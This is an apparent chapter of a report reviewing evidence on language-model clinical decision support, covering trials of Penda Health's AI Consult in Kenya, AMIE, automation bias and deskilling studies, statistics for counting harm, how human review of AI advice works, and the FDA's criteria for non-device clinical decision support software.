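The largest body of evidence from real care comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has about three years of medical training and an internship. Penda's AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o as the officer completes each part of the record. The reply is green for no concern, yellow for advice the officer may open, or red for a warning the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer makes every decision. AI Consult is clinical decision support built on a language model, but it isn't an LLM agent because it doesn't choose its own steps or search databases.

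*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits with and without AI decision support in 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the clinical officers in each clinic access to the system. For the other half, it used shadow deployment, which means running a system on live cases while hiding its output from those giving care. This let the team see which warnings those officers would have received. The two groups had 39,579 visits in total (the abstract gives 39,849).

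A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which officers had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. In the main study period, visits with AI Consult had 32% fewer errors in history-taking, 10% fewer in tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. Korom and colleagues also report that AI Consult prevented one treatment error for about every 14 visits. The two treatment figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from roughly 57% to 49%, which is a useful improvement but still leaves errors in almost half of visits.

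In the first month, when officers simply had the tool, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then coached the officers, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to help them and told each officer how often they left a red warning unresolved. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved warning dropped to 20%, but stayed near 40% in the shadow group. The later results therefore measure the combined effect of AI Consult and Penda's management campaign.

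The ratings also have limitations. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappas between 0.22 and 0.29). OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis. The raters didn't know which officers had the tool, which limits the bias this could cause. But they saw only the notes, which is a harder problem. AI Consult prompts officers to write fuller notes, and a fuller note can make the same care look better.

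Penda also telephoned patients after eight days, but about 61% didn't answer. Of those who did, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Patient outcomes in the Kenyan trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested AI Consult in a randomised trial designed around patient outcomes. It was one of the first such trials of generative AI in the world, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The team randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Officers could ignore the advice, and the trial added no incentives to follow it.

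The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants called patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged each possible failure without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences among clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the clinics' patients were unevenly split between the two groups. Zimmerman had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. In absolute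 terms, the estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a small one. The team designed it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool that only gives advice. At about four US cents per patient, a tool that prevented one failure in ten would have been worthwhile, but this trial would almost certainly not have detected a benefit that small.

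Experts who reviewed notes from 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group, with odds about 70% higher for each. But correct antibiotic use and treatment for high blood pressure were no more common. The 14-day limit may also miss some benefit, because better control of blood pressure prevents strokes years later.

By contrast, *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* reports that models outperformed clinicians on written cases from Kenyan practice, and that in Rwanda they led by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a 5-point scale. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so even better decisions may change few outcomes. Researchers therefore have to choose between measures that the tool can plainly affect, such as the quality of a plan, and measures that matter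 more to patients, such as death. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes this as a difficulty for any trial of a language model. Many studies use the first kind of measure. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review that goes beyond language models, covers 11 studies of AI decision support, of which only five measured any outcome in patients.

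### Doctors who saw the patients and doctors who read the notes

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether reviewers of notes can be misled. The study took place in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, with health workers who had less training than a doctor. Each health worker examined a patient, wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. A doctor at the clinic saw the same patient separately and provided the actual care, so no plan written with the model's help affected any patient. Afterwards, the doctor rated the plans from before and after the feedback without knowing which was which.

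The health workers said the feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. The doctors who had seen the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered that by only about one percentage point, which could be chance. Missing medicines became less common, falling by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, but the number of tests with little clinical value rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

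Three academic physicians also reviewed the notes for 59 of the patients, with two physicians assigned to each patient. They judged that the feedback cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The clinic doctors' ratings for the same patients showed a drop of less than 4 points, again within the range of chance.

The academic physicians may have been right. They had more training, and much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, where the benefit of treatment comes later. But the clinic doctors had met the patients and could judge whether a more aggressive plan was realistic. To get a check that didn't depend on either group's opinion, the team ran laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection on patients with relevant symptoms. With the model's feedback, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more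 unnecessary tests for the other two conditions, and they did not identify more of the patients who had these conditions.

This makes the fall in errors in the first Kenyan study harder to trust, because its raters also worked from notes alone. The Nigerian study tested a different tool with different health workers, so its results can't show how much of the Kenyan improvement was in the notes rather than in the care itself.

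### A diagnostic chatbot in Boston

Some prospective studies have no comparison group because they are meant to test whether a larger trial would be safe. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested Google's AMIE, a chatbot that asks about symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. At a Boston clinic, 100 adults used it within the five days before an urgent appointment. A physician watched every conversation and could stop it if there was a risk of harm, but none had to.

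AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. The clinic's staff received this list before the appointment, so it may have influenced the final diagnosis that the researchers used to score AMIE. Independent physicians rated AMIE's treatment plans about as safe and appropriate as those of the clinic's staff, but less practical and less cost-effective. Neither the staff nor the patients saw AMIE's plans, so the study provides no evidence about the effect of following them.

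The team excluded patients with emergencies, mental health problems or known pregnancies, and required the rest to use a computer instead of a phone. These precautions are sensible in a first study, but they exclude many of the patients for whom bad advice would be most dangerous.

### Counting harm

Suppose two systems each give correct advice in 950 of 1,000 cases. The first system's 50 errors are all minor, such as not telling a patient with a cold to rest. Ten of the second system's errors are missed contraindications that could kill the patient. Both systems are 95% accurate, but the second is less safe.

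Treatment advice can agree with guidelines and still be potentially harmful. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of the earlier version of AI Consult, which officers had to open themselves. Physicians examined 1,469 records from 2024 and judged that 1,455 of the replies (99%) fully or mostly agreed with local guidelines. They also found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 replies (7.8%). Only 14 replies departed from the guidelines, so at least 101 of the potentially harmful ones fully or mostly agreed with them.

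The physicians rated 37 of the 115 as major safety concerns and 78 as minor. They judged that officers had adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42. AI Consult's advice also removed or reduced a risk in the officer's original notes in 118 cases. A fair report would compare the severity of the introduced and prevented errors, not just their number, because one introduced error could be worse than several prevented ones. Follow-up found no patient whom the advice had injured.

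Reviewers need to count omissions separately from bad recommendations, as a share of all necessary actions. If a set of cases requires 500 actions and a system leaves out 40, it has missed 8% of them. Reviewers have to decide which actions are necessary before they see the system's answer, because omissions are easy to overlook in a confident answer.

Evaluators also need to break results down by type of case and patient, because a clinic could not tell from overall averages which model to avoid for a given kind of patient. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions on a scale of 0 to 4 in each of 60 scenarios. In one scenario about reducing the harm from a risky behaviour, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 and Claude Opus 0. In another, from a different group, GPT-5.2 averaged 0 and Claude Opus 1.2.

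In the AI Consult review, harmful advice reached the final record for 13 of 150 patients aged 40 to 59 (9%), but only 25 of 730 aged 18 to 39 (3%). The advice was harmful almost as often in the younger group. The difference arose mainly because officers adopted 13 of the 15 harmful recommendations for the older group, but only 25 of the 56 for the younger one. These numbers are small, but a single overall rate would not have shown the difference. Experiments that deliberately give clinicians wrong advice can test why they accept it.

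None of the 14 patients aged 60 or over received harmful advice, but a sample this small is only weak evidence of safety.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system makes a severe error in a proportion *p* of cases. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no severe errors in *n* of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

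(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation, called the rule of three, gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.

| Independent cases with no severe error | Upper limit for the true rate |
| --- | --- |
| 14 | About 1 in 5 |
| 20 | About 1 in 7 |
| 100 | About 3 in 100 |
| 300 | About 1 in 100 |
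| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

Even if the oncology agent had made no severe errors in its 20 test cases, its true rate of severe errors could still have been as high as one in seven patients. Nobody had to stop any of the 100 conversations with AMIE, but the true rate of conversations that need to be stopped could still be about 3 in 100. At that rate, a clinic with 1,000 visits a day would have about 30 such conversations daily.

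One severe error in 300 cases raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%, and the team would need about 474 cases in total, with no further errors, to bring it back to 1%. The calculation also applies to each group of patients separately. If 30 of the 300 patients have kidney disease and none of their cases has a severe error, the upper limit for that group is still about 10%.

Test cases must be independent, but often they aren't. NOHARM has 1,100 tasks, but 1,000 are variants of the other 100. A system that misunderstands one case will probably misunderstand its variants too, so completing all 1,100 without error would be closer to 100 independent successes than to 1,100. Patients who see the same clinician aren't fully independent cases either, because they get similar care.

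In the Kenyan trial, clinicians used AI Consult in the care of 4,693 patients, and independent reviewers attributed none of the deaths or hospital admissions to it. When planning the trial, the team assumed that, because patients were grouped by clinician, every 1.5 patients would provide about as much information as one independent patient. On that assumption, the AI group was equivalent to about 3,100 independent patients, and the rule gives an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 for serious harm that reviewers could trace to the tool.

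That last condition matters because a reviewer may not recognise harm from advice when the patient was already ill. Comparing total deaths and admissions in the two groups avoids this problem but requires far more patients. In the trial, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or were admitted, too few to show whether the tool made patients safer or less safe. Simulations for the trial suggested that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

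A new model may also make different mistakes from the one researchers tested. The trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, so the limit of 1 in 1,000 applies to that release with Penda's instructions and patients. A clinic that switches to a newer model may well get better advice, but it can't use the results from the trial's 4,693 patients as evidence that the newer model rarely makes severe errors.

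## What human review catches and misses

In the Kenyan trial, AI Consult only gave advice, and a clinical officer made every decision. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) point out in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that official guidance on clinical AI consistently calls for this kind of human oversight but rarely explains where to place it or how to tell whether it works. Expert reviewers make a tool safer only if they prevent more harm than they cause. They can miss mistakes, and they can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

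### When review lowers the error rate

Suppose a tool is wrong in 5% of cases, and a reviewer corrects 60% of those errors but wrongly changes 3% of the correct answers. In 1,000 cases, the tool makes 50 errors, of which 20 remain after review. The reviewer also wrongly changes about 28 of the 950 correct answers.

Final error rate = (5% × 40%) + (95% × 3%) = 2% + 2.85% = 4.85%

Human review prevents a net total of only one or two errors per 1,000 cases. The reviewer catches most of the tool's mistakes and rarely changes a correct answer to a wrong one, but correct answers outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. If the reviewer made more than about 3.2% of the correct answers wrong, the final error rate would be higher than the tool's own.

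| Tool's error rate | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Final error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 60% | 3% | 4.85% |
| 5% | 60% | 1% | 2.95% |
| 5% | 90% | 3% | 3.35% |
| 5% | 45% | 3% | 5.6% |
| 20% | 60% | 3% | 10.4% |
| 1% | 60% | 3% | 3.37% |

The same reviewer nearly halves the number of errors from a poor tool but more than triples the number from a very good one. As tools improve, reviewers therefore have to be more careful about what they change, or review fewer cases. If a hospital can identify the riskiest 200 of 1,000 cases, and these contain 80% of the errors, a reviewer who sees only those cases corrects 24 errors and makes about 5 correct answers wrong. The reviewer does a fifth of the work, and the final error rate across all 1,000 cases is about 3.1%.

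These totals count all errors equally. If the 30 corrected errors were dangerous drug interactions and the 28 new ones were unnecessary blood tests, the review would be well worth having. Counting how often doctors override the tool wouldn't show this.

### What a reviewer needs

To check TxAgent's answer about Prozac and Xolremdi, a doctor needs time to read the Xolremdi label and enough knowledge of pharmacology to see why the liver enzyme matters. They need the label itself, because a summary by the agent would repeat any mistake the agent had made. They also need information the agent doesn't have, such as whether the patient still takes Prozac.

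Finally, the doctor needs the authority to reject the answer. Allan Tucker of Brunel University warns in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025) that doctors may feel safer agreeing with an AI than defending a decision to overrule it. US device law takes account of whether a professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, but a doctor with two minutes per patient may never do so, even if able to.

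Even a careful reviewer adds little if they make the same mistakes as the tool. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 difficult consultations that 13 Spanish family doctors held with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation but displayed them only in a random selection. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. The difference could be due to chance, but even doctors who couldn't see the suggestion often reached the same wrong answer.

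Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure how often clinicians and a model are wrong on the same cases before adopting the model. In their worked example, only the clinician is wrong in 8% of cases, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.71% of cases (9.5% × 7.5%), so the actual overlap is about twice the expected rate. They suggest, as an example limit, rejecting a model if the overlap exceeds 1.2 times the rate expected from independent errors.

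The idea is sound, but the test is very demanding. The team calculated that a clinician and model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could pay experts to judge 20,000 cases. A smaller audit could still find dangerous cases that both the clinician and the model got wrong, even if it couldn't settle whether their errors were independent.

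### Good advice that doctors don't use

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which GPT-4 made little difference to 50 physicians' diagnostic scores. The physicians had an hour for up to six written cases, and graders who didn't know who had used GPT-4 scored their reasoning, diagnoses and next steps. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 4 points worse with GPT-4 to 8 points better. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92%, against 76% for the physicians who used it.

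The physicians therefore had access to a model that could outscore them but gained little from it. They may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed good suggestions, but *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) notes that the trial didn't test any of these explanations. Physicians in the NOHARM study also left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4, so the problem did not end with GPT-4. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that people tend to override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and that this well-documented tendency is strongest among highly trained experts.

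A 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues supports this mixed picture. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that clinicians with a language model did better on average than clinicians without one on several measures of diagnosis. Amoei and colleagues add that these teams did not reliably beat the clinician or the model alone, whichever was better.

Physicians who know how to use a model may gain more from it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan completed by 58 physicians who had been trained to use language models. Those with access to a model scored 71.4% on average, and those without scored 42.6%. The model alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians using it. Because both groups were trained, the trial can't show how much the training contributed.

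### Bad advice that doctors follow

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether trained physicians would notice when a model was wrong. The trial involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

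About 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, physicians lost about 28 points on each.

Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the problem even though it didn't prevent it. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than none. A simulated study of 223 health professionals allowed that comparison, and according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong advice lowered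 their accuracy significantly below baseline.

Experience partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, a far higher share than for a product in use, so these figures can't predict error rates in a clinic. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a smaller simulation with 20 radiology residents, in which seniority also appeared to protect against wrong estimates.

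Less experienced doctors may also have the most to gain. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased output greatly reduced the benefit. Clinics with few specialists could therefore benefit most from a good tool, but they could also be the least able to notice when a tool is unreliable.

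Reviewers also tend to miss what the tool misses. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Omissions, the main source of severe errors in NOHARM, are hard to review because the reviewer sees no recommendation to reject.

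Most of this evidence comes from simulations, and participants may take more care when a real patient could be hurt. But automation bias also occurs in real clinics. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of automated heart readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

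### Time pressure and explanations

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimates. The AI improved their performance overall, but wrong AI estimates led experts to abandon correct judgments at a rate of about 7%. Time limits on half of the images made these errors larger but not more frequent. A hospital that adds review without reducing the number of cases per hour may therefore get larger errors from the same reviewers.

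Explanations might make checking faster. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. The output was either a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possibilities with brief reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. Radiologists given the step-by-step argument were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working without AI. The gains from the other two formats were small enough that they could be due to chance.

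Spitzer and colleagues' figures for wrong advice give little support to their conclusion that the explanation helped doctors identify and correct the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the model 30.4% of the time with the step-by-step argument and 30.6% with the single diagnosis. With the ranked list, they chose the wrong first item 80% of the time. These rates come from only a few cases, since GPT-4 was wrong on four to seven of the 20, depending on the format.

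GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it wrote a step-by-step argument, so the radiologists who saw those arguments had better advice. The format kept its advantage after a statistical adjustment for this, but not in the subset of cases where all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong. That subset leaves out cases in which the advice made the most difference, so it's still unclear whether the format itself helped. The trial gives a reason to show doctors the model's argument, but no reason to expect that reading it will help them notice a wrong diagnosis.

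### Whether reviewers lose their skills

A reviewer who relies on a tool for years may get worse at working without it. In the earlier example, a fall in the correction rate from 60% to 45% would raise the final error rate to 5.6%, which is higher than the error rate of the tool alone.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres, which in late 2021 introduced software that highlights possible polyps during the examination. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of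 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This observational study compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre that the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software was introduced, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Osmani also doubted that doctors with over 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could affect how much they found.

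The patients also differed between the two periods, but one difference should have raised detection rather than lowered it, because the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. However, doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggest that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, which becomes unsafe only if hospitals let the unaided skill lapse. They recommend regular practice with the software switched off. Budzyń and colleagues, replying to this and other letters, describe their own study as hypothesis-generating and call for proper trials.

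*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a prospective trial in Norway, has since found no loss of skill. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used similar software. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software. Their rate after its removal was 36.3%, which was no different from the start once the team adjusted for differences such as patients' ages and reasons for the examination.

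For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were between 24% lower and 12% higher after the software was removed than before it was introduced. A drop as large as the Polish study's adjusted estimate of 31% therefore looks unlikely in this group, though the comparison is rough because the two studies counted different growths. The software also didn't help these doctors, who may have paid it little attention and so had little chance to become dependent on it. Neither study tested whether doctors who use treatment advice get worse at planning treatment.

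### Ways to organise review

Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's advice should preserve the reviewer's independence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that this reduces over-reliance in experiments on AI-assisted decisions. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 built for collaboration. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who recorded their own answers first scored 82% after seeing it, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher.

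The trial doesn't settle whether it is safer for the AI or the physician to answer first. The AI alone scored 87%, so physicians usually gained by agreeing with it, and the researchers planted no errors for them to catch. Everett and colleagues had instructed the model to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but Amoei and colleagues report that in a sample of 58 cases, the model repeated all of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. Software can prevent this by withholding the physician's answer until the model has finished its analysis.

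Linking each claim to its source makes the answer easier to check. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. A link from "contraindicated with Prozac" to the exact sentence in the label would make checking that easy, but a link to a forty-page paper might not. None of the trials above tested such links. Zheng and colleagues counted how many sentences in Roche's draft safety reports were supported, but did not test whether readers who had the sources caught more errors.

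Showing reviewers what data is missing can help them catch omissions. A screen could display "no kidney test found since March" or "search stopped at 100 results", which would give the reviewer something to act on. The breast-screening experiment shows why this might help, but it didn't test such a display. The tool also has to detect that something is missing, and the agent that Singh and colleagues audited often didn't indicate that a list might be incomplete.

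A large trial supports second review of high-risk cases, though in screening rather than treatment. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women, software scored each mammogram in the AI group for risk. One radiologist read most of these mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. Sánchez reports that the AI group had 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, with 44% less reading. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the AI group. The software also marked suspicious areas, so the higher detection rate can't be attributed to the second reader alone. For treatment advice, Amoei and colleagues suggest sending a case to an independent second clinician whenever the first clinician disagrees with the model, but they have not yet tested this.

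Requiring approval before irreversible actions limits the harm an unnoticed error can do. For example, an agent might prepare a prescription that the hospital's software won't send until a named doctor approves it. Mozi pauses for approval in a similar way. An expert once overruled its choice of binding site, which shows that this design can work but not how often it does. Reviewers can also start approving out of habit. Even after coaching, Penda's clinical officers acknowledged some red warnings without resolving them.

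### A scientist checking a long workflow

A scientist reviewing an agent's analysis usually has more time than a doctor with a waiting patient and can run the analysis again, but also has far more to check. A twelve-step workflow may produce thousands of rows of data and a single chart. People defer to software more as its output gets harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Blinded chemists couldn't tell MAGI's molecules from real ones, so judging the finished product by eye is a weak test.

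In the earlier example of a twelve-step chain with independent errors, about 22% of runs contained an error. Suppose a scientist reads only the final report, catches 20% of the flawed runs and wrongly rejects 3% of the sound ones. About 18% of the runs they accept are still flawed. If they caught 60% of the flawed runs, about 10% of the accepted runs would be flawed.

A scientist who rejects a sound run usually loses only the time needed to repeat it, but a doctor who wrongly changes a prescription may harm a patient. Scientists can therefore be more suspicious than doctors, as long as they repeat a doubtful run rather than just discard the drugs it suggested.

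To catch more errors, the scientist needs the original data, the code, the settings and a log of every tool call. One person may not have all the expertise needed. A biologist might recognise the wrong version of a protein, while a statistician would notice a filter that the agent had loosened. Checks are most useful early, before a mistake spreads, so the biologist should confirm the gene, protein and disease before the agent starts an expensive step. That reviewer needs the authority to stop the run, even if the laboratory has already booked the next experiment.

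An independent check usually means redoing part of the work. A human scientist found the discrepancy in Robin's ripasudil result by analysing the same experiment separately. Reading the agent's report would probably not have revealed it. When a full second analysis is impractical, the scientist can redo one important step with different software or include a sample with a known answer. They can also write down what they expect before opening the results, as a doctor can record a diagnosis before seeing the agent's advice.

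A laboratory can use Qazi and colleagues' method to measure how well its human review works. It could plant errors, such as a wrong protein or a missing column of data, in a few practice runs, then count how many errors its reviewers find and how many correct runs they reject.

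## When decision-support software counts as a medical device

In the United States, human review also affects which software the FDA regulates. Software intended to help diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, and its maker may need the FDA's permission to sell it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support (CDS) software from the definition of a medical device. One condition is that a health professional can check the reasons for the software's advice. The FDA calls the excluded software non-device CDS.

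*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the FDA interprets the exclusion. This guidance, dated 29 January, replaced a version of 6 January, which had replaced one from 2022. The FDA describes the 29 January change as a minor correction that removed a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. The exclusion is law, but the guidance isn't binding, so a company can take another approach that satisfies the law.

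### The four criteria

Software is non-device CDS only if its maker:

1. does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body;
2. intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a published trial;
3. intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease; and
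4. intends it to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

Criteria 1 and 2 concern the software's inputs. A single blood test result is medical information, while readings from a glucose sensor worn all day form a pattern, which the FDA defines as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements. The boundary isn't sharp. Software that suggests intravenous fluids based on a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry results can be non-device CDS, but software that estimates the size of a heart attack from a series of troponin readings over 24 hours is a device.

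Under Criterion 3, health professionals include nurses and pharmacists as well as doctors. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers meets the definition of a device. A list of treatment options, ranked or not, satisfies the criterion, but a specific instruction to give one treatment does not.

Several of the FDA's examples of non-device CDS resemble TxAgent's work, including software that warns of drug interactions and software that recommends a drug in line with its current label. If a company sold TxAgent to doctors, its answer about Prozac and Xolremdi might well qualify as non-device CDS. The FDA expects such software to name its source and link to an up-to-date version, such as the label on the government website DailyMed. An agent that used an old stored copy of the label would not meet that expectation.

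### What a clinician must be able to check

For software to meet Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, users and patients, and the information the software needs. It should also describe in plain language how the software produces its recommendations, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation studies. With each recommendation, the software should show the clinician the relevant facts about the patient and anything missing or unexpected in the data.

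Two of the FDA's examples show that the information software displays can determine whether it is a device, even if the algorithm is the same. In one, software ranks approved cancer drugs by analysing the outcomes of clinical studies. It gives the oncologist the full study reports, a summary of each study's strength, the studies that best match the patient and the warnings on the drugs' labels. This software is non-device CDS. In the other, software ranks depression treatments in much the same way but doesn't provide the full reports or identify the best-matching studies, so it is a device.

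A large training set doesn't make up for missing explanations. In another of the FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The software is a device because the doctor can't see which information from the patient's record it used or which factors most influenced the result.

An LLM agent could meet some of these recommendations by showing its tool calls and the records it retrieved. It would also have to disclose missing data, which is harder if a database returns only part of a list without warning. Describing a commercial language model's training data would be as difficult here as under the FDA's draft guidance on drugs.

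Criterion 4 does not require the advice to be accurate. The FDA recommends that makers describe their validation results, but it sets no minimum standard for them and doesn't review non-device software before sale. The criterion also depends on what the maker intends clinicians to be able to do, so the software doesn't become a device just because a doctor accepts every recommendation without opening the studies.

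### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave one recommendation instead of a list was a device. The FDA still considers that a specific treatment output fails Criterion 3, but it now doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This enforcement discretion covers, for example, software that recommends a particular approved antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

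This software is still legally a device. The law firm Cooley writes in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that software giving a single recommendation can now be non-device CDS, but the FDA's wording doesn't support that. Gonzalez and Newberger point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the result is the same for developers, except that the FDA can later withdraw its discretion. A company that relies on this discretion is therefore less secure than one whose product meets all four criteria.

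Covington, another law firm, notes that the FDA doesn't define when only one option is clinically appropriate. This is a particular problem for agents because they compose each answer when asked, and might name one drug either because nothing else is suitable or because their search missed the alternatives. The maker of a conventional program can decide in advance when the program will give a single answer, and check those cases against guidelines.

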